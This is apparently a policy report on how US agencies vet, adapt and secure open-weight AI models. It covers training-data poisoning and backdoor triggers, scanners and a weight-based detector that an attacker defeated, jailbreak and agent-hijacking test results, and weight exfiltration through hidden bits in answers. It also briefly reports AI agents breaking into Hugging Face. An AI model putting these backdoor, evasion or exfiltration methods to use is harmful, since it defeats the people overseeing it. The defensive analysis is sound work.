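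The objections apply much more to publishing a model than to using one. If a model is already public, adversaries have it whether or not an agency installs it. A government that pays for a new open model has to answer these objections more fully.

### DeepSeek and the origin of open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. An American ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the release. Dahlgren had asked months earlier whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if those disappeared, and R1 made the question urgent.

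Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, reports that downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face overtook those of US models in 2025. Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have built Chinese open models into their products. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, however. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider the later Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many commercial coding tasks.

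Brackett compares dependence on another country's models to dependence on its telecommunications equipment, and wants federal buying rules to address the origin of models used for sensitive work. This complicates Dahlgren's case for competition, because open models give the Pentagon few additional suppliers if the best ones come from a rival country.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July, the Trump administration wrote that America needed "leading open models founded on American values." It argued that such models could become global standards, and that many governments and businesses had data too sensitive to send to suppliers of closed models.

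The administration let developers choose between open and closed release. Its measures for open models were mostly indirect, such as easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, which the agency had proposed monitoring for danger a year earlier.

The plan called for a procurement "toolbox" that would let any federal agency choose among multiple models and customise them. This would help spread both open and closed models across government.

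The plan also aims for containment. It says data centres running AI for the military and intelligence agencies "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". These are the attackers at the top of RAND's scale, though the plan sets no Security Level. It tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead work on new technical standards for these sites, and calls for more agencies to adopt classified computing.

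Protecting sensitive models and spreading AI in government conflict mainly over closed frontier models, since the weights of open models are already public and need no protection. Agencies face this conflict less often the better open models can do the same work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Dahlgren compared developers' own scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 87.3 in July 2024, slightly above GPT-4's 86.5 from 16 months earlier and close to the best closed models' 88.7. He warned that MMLU gave an incomplete picture and that models were increasingly overfitted to benchmarks.

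Later studies usually measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this using an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's method to cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a cyber assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides the newest figures, measuring the lag in days.

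| Date | What the study measured | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon Ergo | Raschka |

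The lag varies with the task, which supports the warning in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) that a single number doesn't show which abilities are behind. The lag also varies with the model's country of origin. Kimi is Chinese and Ergo is American, so on Raschka's figures an agency that rules out Chinese models is about six months behind instead of three.

The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because the United States has tightened access to rented chips and its AI companies have made distillation harder. The same article reports that the leading closed model scores 65 points on one widely used index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. If closed models have just improved sharply, the gap in points can be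 large even when the lag in time is short.

Six months is short by the standards of government approval. If closed models take as long to reach classified networks as GPT-4 did, an open model that an agency can approve quickly may be newer than the closed one already there. It may also be good enough for summarising documents or searching records, but six months could matter a great deal in cyber operations against an opponent with the best available model.

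The same figures mean that NTIA's policymaking runway is short. If open models match a dangerous closed one within three to seven months, the government has that long to recognise the danger, agree on a restriction and persuade other countries to adopt it. A smaller gap makes open models more useful to agencies but gives the government less time to act before adversaries have the same capabilities.

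## 2025 to 2026: bringing outside models into government networks

An agency that installs an open-weight model has to worry about tampering rather than theft of the original. Somebody may have altered the files, or trained a hidden behaviour into the model, before it arrived. Isolating the network makes it harder for a tampered model to send secrets out, but the model can still mislead analysts or write unsafe code for them.

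Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor or Trojan, and the input that sets it off a trigger. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians. An attacker could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. With a language model, the trigger could be a phrase. If analysts use the model to summarise foreign reports, an adversary could put the phrase in a report it expects them to collect, without access to their network.

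### Choosing a source and checking the files

Suppose an agency wants to use an open model with 14 billion weights to search and summarise maintenance records on a secret network. Wilcom, in Federal News Network, advises agencies to treat any model as part of a software supply chain, with clear rules for acquiring, hosting, updating and retiring it. The agency would therefore first decide whose model to accept. The Pentagon and some other agencies already bar Chinese models from government systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

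Such a rule is hard to apply because developers retrain published models and release the results under new names, so an American company's model may descend from Alibaba's Qwen. Fedasiuk (2026) warns in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that a broad ban could cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models was hard to track. The agency needs to know who trained the original model, who has changed it since, and on what data.

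The agency then downloads the model from the developer's own account, because using a copy that someone else has compressed or repackaged would mean trusting them too. To check the download, the agency computes its hash, a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and compares it with the hash the developer published. An intruder who controls the download site could replace both the file and a hash displayed next to it. The developer can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key kept elsewhere. A valid signature on a matching hash proves that the agency has the file the developer released, though the developer may have released a compromised model.

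The agency also has to look for ordinary malicious software. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some model files can run commands as soon as someone loads them. This is a known danger of pickle, an older Python format that rebuilds a model by following instructions in the file. The agency can require a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels. It can also first open the files on a disposable machine with no network connection.

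Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. He cites this as evidence that poisoned models are already on the market, but a flagged file isn't necessarily an attack, and the count doesn't show how many models have backdoors in their weights. He also describes a technique, disclosed by Pillar Security in July 2025, for hiding malicious instructions in a type of model file, of which 1.5 million are in common use. Reviewers therefore have to read the text and settings that come with the weights as well as search for code.

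Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, sorted the risks to AI data by whether existing practices, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, could handle them. Most could be handled this way, but he found two clear exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Encrypting a model that was trained on poisoned data, for example, does not remove the effects of the poisoning.

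### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A developer can deliberately train any behaviour into its own model, but it may also release a backdoored model by accident, because much of its training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until recently, it was unclear how much of that text an attacker would have to control. Earlier studies assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents.

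Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it met the trigger and produce gibberish afterwards.

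One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by 50. By the end of training, the trigger raised it by more than 200.

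The team also tested fine-tuning, which agencies can use to adapt models. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it through the company's public interface. So if a contractor slips poisoned examples into an agency's training set, the agency can't counteract them by adding more clean ones.

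These attacks were simple, and the largest model was much smaller than today's leading open models. The team didn't plant a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions on a user's behalf, which would matter more to a military than one that produces gibberish. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Microsoft points to earlier work in which Anthropic failed to remove planted backdoors with several kinds of safety training. An agency's own fine-tuning therefore may not remove a backdoor from a model it has doubts about.

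### Searching a model for triggers

An agency can't find a trigger by guessing, because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and a trigger may combine several. Microsoft released research in February 2026 on a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on three regularities in backdoored models:

- **Leaked examples.** When the researchers prompted a backdoored model with only the markers that normally structure a conversation, it often reproduced fragments of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
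- **Concentrated attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its range of likely answers collapses towards the one the attacker chose.
- **Tolerance of errors.** Part of the trigger, sometimes a single token, can be enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner collects text that the model leaks, extracts recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it needs the weight files. An agency can therefore scan an open model, but not one it can only query over a network.

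Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the harmful output varies. It found a working trigger in most of the six such models tested.

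Other researchers have questioned whether leaked text is reliable enough to build on in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They gave a model a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, then had it generate text 512 times without a prompt. Only one result was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the premise on a single backdoor and did not test the full scanner, which uses special prompts and many settings. Still, it suggests that a trigger based on a topic and tone is harder to find than a fixed phrase. The one relevant text did stand out when the researchers compared the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model.

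Detectors can also look better on standard tests than they are. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that they miss far more backdoors when the attacker trains the model on poisoned data much more or less intensively than usual. Because attackers choose how to train, a high score on backdoors planted in the usual way may be weak evidence that a detector would catch one planted by a state.

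### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model to test it carries some risk, and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, offers a way to avoid it. Khilar, an independent researcher, starts with a fine-tuned model and the trusted model it came from. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For every token *t* in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly those changes act on it, *s(t)*. It then compares the result with the average *μ(t)* and standard deviation *σ(t)* across several clean fine-tunes of the same model:

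*z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)*

The comparison is essential because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to amplify the same tokens. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. With it, the highest-scoring word was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

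Khilar then attacked the method by adding a penalty for high scores while training the backdoor, which an attacker who knows the formula could also do. With that penalty the method recovered no triggers at any strength tried, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. The models had well under a billion weights and answered questions about capital cities, so the results may not carry over to a model an agency would use. The method also needs a trusted ancestor to subtract from the model being checked. It could therefore help an agency check a contractor's fine-tuning of a model it already accepts, but not a new model by a developer it distrusts.

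There may be no complete solution to backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs certain kinds of networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. But Kaneko, another theorist, argues that an inspector with access to a model's weights can reconstruct any trigger the model could learn from poisoned examples. If both are right, agencies have a better chance of catching outsiders who poison a developer's data than of catching a developer who builds in a backdoor.

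IARPA's research programme on the problem, TrojAI, had similarly mixed results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese et al., 2026) examines how well detectors performed and how often "natural" Trojans, accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit, appeared. Resilience Media (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. It also reports that detection methods for images often work poorly on language models. Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis works best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures."

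An agency should therefore give a clean scan less weight than a detection. If a scanner finds a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever someone types it, the agency has direct evidence and can reject the model. A clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate models has a backdoor and a scanner catches 36 in every 41. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of hiding one, but if the attacker designed the backdoor to evade that scanner, the chance is still 1 in 100.

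### US government tests of Chinese models

Agencies can also test how a model behaves under attacks that require no backdoor. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its first major comparison of Chinese and American models, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them, and by more than 20 percent on software engineering and cyber tasks.

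The security results matter more for an agency choosing a model. CAISI tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. On average, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

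For the agency with the maintenance records, hijacking is the bigger problem. Its users have clearances, and CAISI noted in a later evaluation that anyone who controls an open model can remove its safeguards anyway. But those users will still give the model documents that other people wrote, and one could contain an attacker's instructions.

In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. In July 2026, CAISI worked with UK AISI on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which The Decoder covers in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The table compares the 2026 results with those of the first DeepSeek evaluation.

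| Evaluation | Model | Capability | Security or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to jailbreak and hijack than US models |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier | CAISI published results on capability and cost only |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about 6 months earlier | Mixed; the model helps agents develop cyber exploits |
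| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind US leaders | Safeguards did not block exploit development |

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation also shows why an agency needs to run its own tests. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a published software engineering benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished one, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An agency that relied on the developer's report could overestimate how well the model would handle unfamiliar tasks in the agency's own work.

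CAISI has a political role as well as a technical one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its 2025 findings as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI also reported results less flattering to American models, such as V4 Pro costing less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. According to NIST, CAISI has since agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models during procurement for USAi, that agency's AI platform. Shared tests could spare agencies from repeating the same work.

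### Tests that depend on who is asking

A model may behave differently when its prompt mentions a government user. In May 2026 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Help Net Security reports. In one test, the company asked the models for the same administrative tool for a generic user and for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's government version had about 130 percent more vulnerabilities. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases, while Claude's code was more secure in the government version.

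Booz Allen did not claim that anyone had planted this behaviour, and it called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The behaviour may have arisen by accident from the models' training data, like the natural Trojans in IARPA's programme. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score in the test, lower than Claude's, so country of origin was a poor guide to code quality. An agency can learn more by testing each candidate model with the instructions and job titles its staff will use.

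Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that no solid evidence has established that Chinese models contain deliberate backdoors. This is weak reassurance, because a good backdoor would leave no evidence in ordinary use. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. But the same concern applies to every model whose training an agency can't observe, including American ones. Banning Chinese models removes one possible source of backdoors but doesn't make them easier to detect in other models.

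A writer for Just Security would go further and have the government and American developers agree on standards for testing models for jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors. Any model that passed would be treated as safe. CAISI's work shows that testers can measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks and hijacking, but passing a backdoor test would only mean that current scanners had found nothing. NIST can't make such standards binding, so the Pentagon or another buyer would have to write them into its contracts.

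### Moving the model and training it further

Once the agency accepts the model, it copies the files to the secret network on a disk or through a cross domain solution. It computes the hash again there to catch any change during the transfer. It also runs a fixed set of questions on both networks and compares the answers, because different chips or software versions can make the same weights perform worse. The original stays on the open network with its hash, its test results and a record of who approved it.

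The agency now has to decide whether to train the model on its maintenance records. If it does, it must test the model again, because fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which a backdoor activated only after someone fine-tuned the model, so a scan of the downloaded file would have tested a dormant version. The same review describes triggers split into several short strings across a conversation, which a test that uses one message at a time would miss.

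Training also creates new secret material. The agency can reduce the amount with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change as the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many.

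The agency can keep these numbers in a separate file, called an adapter. The base model remains public, and the adapter contains everything learned from the secret records. Different offices can share one copy of the base model and load only the adapters their users are allowed to access. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so the agency has to train new adapters when it updates the base model.

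### What the adapted weights may reveal

An adapter or fine-tuned model is only as sensitive as the information someone could extract from it. The best recent evidence on extraction comes from research on backdoors. Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more often, and more closely, than their clean training data. The poisoned examples were added late and taught the model something unusual, and the same could be true of an agency's secret records. The prompts that extracted these examples contained no clue about their content, so an attacker might not need to know which records the agency had used.

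That experiment doesn't measure how much of an agency's own data would leak. Poisoned examples repeat the same trigger many times, so they are easy to memorise, whereas a given maintenance report may appear only once among thousands. The test with the fictional franchise found only one relevant text in 512 attempts. That rate is discouraging for anyone hunting a backdoor and only partly reassuring for anyone guarding secrets, because a user with an ordinary account could make thousands of attempts. At the same rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 20 relevant texts, though a relevant text need not contain a real record.

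A thief who took the adapted weights could make unlimited attempts to extract training data without being seen, and could also compare the weights with the public original. Khilar's method recovers words from a trigger rather than whole documents, but it shows that the difference between two sets of weights can reveal something about the training data without anyone running the model.

Until someone can measure this leakage reliably, the cautious choice is to give adapted weights the highest classification of any record used to train them. The agency then has to protect the weights as carefully as the records, and may want to keep them in one of the theft-resistant computing sites designed for closed frontier models. Staff on the secret network can't use a model trained on top-secret reports, even for a task that involves no top-secret information. If the agency trains a model on records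 from several restricted programmes, only people cleared for all of them can safely use it. These restrictions make adapted models harder to share, because another office that wants the same improvement has to repeat the training on records it is allowed to hold.

Retrieval avoids most of this because the records stay outside the model. The agency can withdraw a record by deleting it, whereas a fine-tuned model may need retraining without it. The agency can also see which records contributed to an answer. Wilcom, in Federal News Network, recommends logging who asked each question, which model ran, what the system retrieved and which filters it applied.

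But retrieval makes the model read more outside documents, which creates more opportunities for hijacking. It also can't teach the model much about how to do a task. An agency that wants a model to write reports in an unusual format may still need to fine-tune it, and could do so with invented or unclassified examples. Retrieval is the better choice for the maintenance records because staff mostly need facts from particular documents.

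### Release, updates and the cloud lag

The agency can release the model to a small group first and keep the previous version as a fallback. Because it holds the weights, it can also monitor the model's internal activity during use. In controlled tests described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on this activity almost always detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. Nobody has shown that this works on a backdoor designed to defeat it. If the agency keeps logs and researchers discover a trigger phrase a year later, the agency can search its old queries and documents for the phrase and find the answers that may have been corrupted.

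Isolated networks get new models late, as happened with GPT-4. Federal News Network notes that security improvements also reach government cloud regions later than commercial ones. An isolated agency may therefore keep using a model with a flaw that the supplier has already fixed for the public. Wilcom warns that agencies may respond by building makeshift workarounds, which nobody has tested as thoroughly as the service they replace. He works for a contractor that sells to these agencies and gives no figures for the delay, but any slow approval process creates this risk.

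An agency that uses an open model does not have to wait for a cloud company, but it must find out about flaws itself and repeat the checks for each new version. Automated tests and saved results can shorten this work, and exchanging checked models between enclaves would let agencies reuse each other's work. But agencies that skip the checks to keep up with new releases lose the protection against tampering.

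### One repository, many agencies

If many agencies get their models from Hugging Face, they share its weaknesses, however well they isolate their own networks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the site. Such a break-in matters to agencies even if the intruders change no models, because someone with enough control over a repository could replace a popular model, change the hash beside it or take over a developer's account. The altered file could reach dozens of separate networks before anyone noticed. Downloading from a second site offers no protection if that site copies its files from the first.

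It is unclear who is responsible for preventing this. When Pillar Security reported its hidden-instruction technique, Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue, according to Fedasiuk. He proposes that the Commerce Department require repositories to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He also suggests that NIST certify the integrity of weights, much as independent laboratories certify electrical goods. He concedes that no certificate can guarantee the absence of a backdoor, and that strict rules could push developers towards foreign sites that do no screening. He aims to make poisoning harder for casual attackers, and scanning for known signs is enough to do that.

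A government could instead keep its own store of approved models, with hashes and signatures collected directly from the developers. Agencies could then keep working if a public site closed or came under attack. The store would also become a valuable target, since a bad file approved once would spread to every agency that trusted the approval. Separate storage helps only if the people who run it check each model independently. If the store copied an altered file from Hugging Face during an undetected break-in, it would keep that file even after Hugging Face removed it.

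## 2025 to 2026: designing computing sites that resist theft

In 2024 RAND thought no laboratory could yet reach SL5, its top level of protection for model weights. Over the next two years, researchers and security engineers began to work out what buildings, networks, chips and staffing rules a site at that level would need.

### Nevo's national programme

Nevo, first author of RAND's study, proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the federal government lead the work. Nevo argued that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it.

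Nevo wanted the government to develop the tools and sites for SL5 in advance, without asking laboratories to adopt it immediately, so that laboratories or agencies could use them quickly if a model became strategically important. Secure buildings and chips take years to produce, and a developer may find out only after training that a model needs this much protection. He proposed that the White House coordinate work in five areas over two to three years.

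| Area | Main proposals | Agencies that would lead or help |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Share the government's anti-tamper technology; fund chips that resist physical attack; trace components from factory to data centre | Commerce Department, National Science Foundation, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
| **Software** | Audit the code AI companies rely on; replace insecure parts; prove mathematically that critical code behaves as intended | NSA, DARPA, CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) |
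| **Personnel** | Develop screening for staff with sensitive access; harden every interface to the weights; protect staff from threats | CISA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, CAISI |
| **Facilities** | Study feasibility; build small pilot sites; then build full-scale data centres | Pentagon, Energy Department, CAISI |
| **Cross-asset support** | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a foreign state would; share intelligence about real threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

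The pilot sites would run models but not train them from scratch. They could handle sensitive work for government customers while engineers tested the security, and could take in a model if it turned out, after training, to need protection. Nevo put the cost of the full-scale sites at "tens of billions" of dollars, without a breakdown. The government would own these sites and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

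### What the first SL5 standard covers

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned part of this into written requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include staff from AI laboratories, data centre companies and government. The project aims to let US laboratories activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse all of it.

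Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and came out in May. It is a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many government systems already follow. It covers only measures that laboratories must start preparing years ahead for SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. Later versions will cover most ordinary controls, building on the Pentagon's requirements for IL6. Version 0.1 also postpones measures aimed specifically at AI models that might try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems.

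They had a large gap to close. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She called this her own estimate because laboratories don't publish their levels.

The standard is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The authors expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so the standard can forbid any connection between the secure network and the outside world. This ban doesn't suit a supplier whose customers connect from outside. An agency could use a model at an SL5 site from a terminal inside the secure network, but not from its ordinary office computers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open research question whether models could answer users'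 requests at all under SL5.

### A network inside a network

The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, can connect several buildings in different cities. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. The network lets researchers work in San Francisco while the data centre is elsewhere, which matters because, as Thiergart said, few engineers would agree to move to the desert.

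The weights stay in the inner layer, in what the standard calls Weight Enclaves, where training, fine-tuning and all other work that needs them takes place. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network link to another enclave. Its machines run only code that someone has tested and signed, so researchers can't run untested commands on the weights. They can experiment more freely in the outer layer, where AI models may also run code that humans haven't fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined machine.

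Both layers sit in rooms whose design is based on US rules for storing highly classified intelligence. The rooms have interlocking doors that prevent one person from following another in, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Metal shielding around the racks in a Weight Enclave must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This makes it much harder to recover information from the computers' electrical emissions.

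An air gap doesn't keep out poisoned documents or hidden instructions in the outside data that laboratories need for training. The standard requires staff to hold all such data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and a person must review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

### Limits on outgoing data

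A Weight Enclave has to send out some data, or its models would be useless. The standard therefore requires hardware that physically limits how much data can leave per second. Even an intruder who takes over every computer inside can't exceed that limit.

For a model with *N* weights stored at *B* bytes each, and a connection that carries *r* bits per second, the time needed to send the whole model is:

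*t = 8NB / r*

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days over one of 1 megabit per second. During those 93 days, the security team could notice the theft and cut the connection.

The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the model or by taking it from several places at once.

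| Conditions at 1 megabit per second | Time to remove the model |
|---|---|
| One enclave, full model | 93 days |
| One enclave, model compressed to a tenth of its size | 9 days |
| Ten enclaves, each leaking a different tenth of the full model | 9 days |
| Ten enclaves and a compressed model | 22 hours |

The compression row follows RAND's advice to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. The rows for ten enclaves assume the thief has got into all ten, which is difficult. But a government that puts the same closed model on ten separate networks multiplies the total capacity for outgoing data, even if each network has a strict limit.

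Serving more people has a similar effect. A token of English text is roughly 4 bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. If each answer appears at 50 tokens per second, the enclave can serve about 600 people at once. To serve 60,000, it would need a limit near 100 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the full model in less than a day.

A careful thief wouldn't use the whole connection, because users would notice if their answers stopped. If the thief hid pieces of the weights in 1 percent of the traffic, the theft would take about 25 years at the lower limit. At the higher limit, it would take 93 days, or 9 with compression. The limit therefore protects a model used by a few hundred researchers much better than one used across a large department.

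RAND's stricter suggestion is that the data leaving in a year should total no more than 1 percent of the weights' size. For this model, that is about 2,500 bits per second, enough for one or two answers at a time. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A laboratory can send more answers under a low limit by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the final answer.

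A limit on the network also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a disk that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. The standard can't ban disks, because it requires staff to use encrypted ones for any transfer too large for the connection, such as moving a model to another enclave. The encryption protects the model only while the thief can't get the key, so the people who carry the disk shouldn't also control the key.

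This rule could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data continuously. The authors speculate that sites might exchange updates on disks once a day. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

A thief who controls the machine that generates answers could hide data in their wording. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word and picks among them at random. The thief can make these choices deliberately instead, encoding a few bits of the model's weights in a sentence that looks normal.

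In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a defence against theft through data hidden in a model's answers. The server has to choose words using random numbers that a separate, trusted machine can reproduce. That machine reruns the model on the same prompts and checks whether the answers match. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so the researchers measured how much variation to expect and looked for answers that differed by more. They reported that, on a model with 30 billion weights, this slowed theft by more than 200 times while rarely flagging a legitimate answer.

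In the 60,000-user example, a 200-fold reduction would lengthen the theft from 93 days to about 51 years, or 5 years with compression. But the researchers tested models far smaller than the example's, and the trusted machine needs its own access to the weights. The site has to protect that machine at least as well as the first one and pay for the extra computing.

### Two-person access and vetting

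The standard requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of five staff "sensitivity levels". Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be in the secure rooms at all times. Anyone below the top level, including a technician from the chip supplier, needs a continuous escort.

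Requiring two people to approve a transfer helps most against an insider acting alone. If 1 in 100 employees were willing to steal a model, and the company paired employees at random, both people would be willing in only about 1 pair in 10,000. But a foreign intelligence service can recruit two people who often work together, or deceive the second person into approving a transfer. The company can make this harder by changing the pairs.

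Vetting is supposed to reduce the number of disloyal employees. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the laboratory interviews the references of people seeking the two highest levels. It screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, with closer monitoring in between for those with more access. RAND had recommended screening people with access to weights every six months at SL3, two security levels lower, so the draft is less demanding about how often staff are screened.

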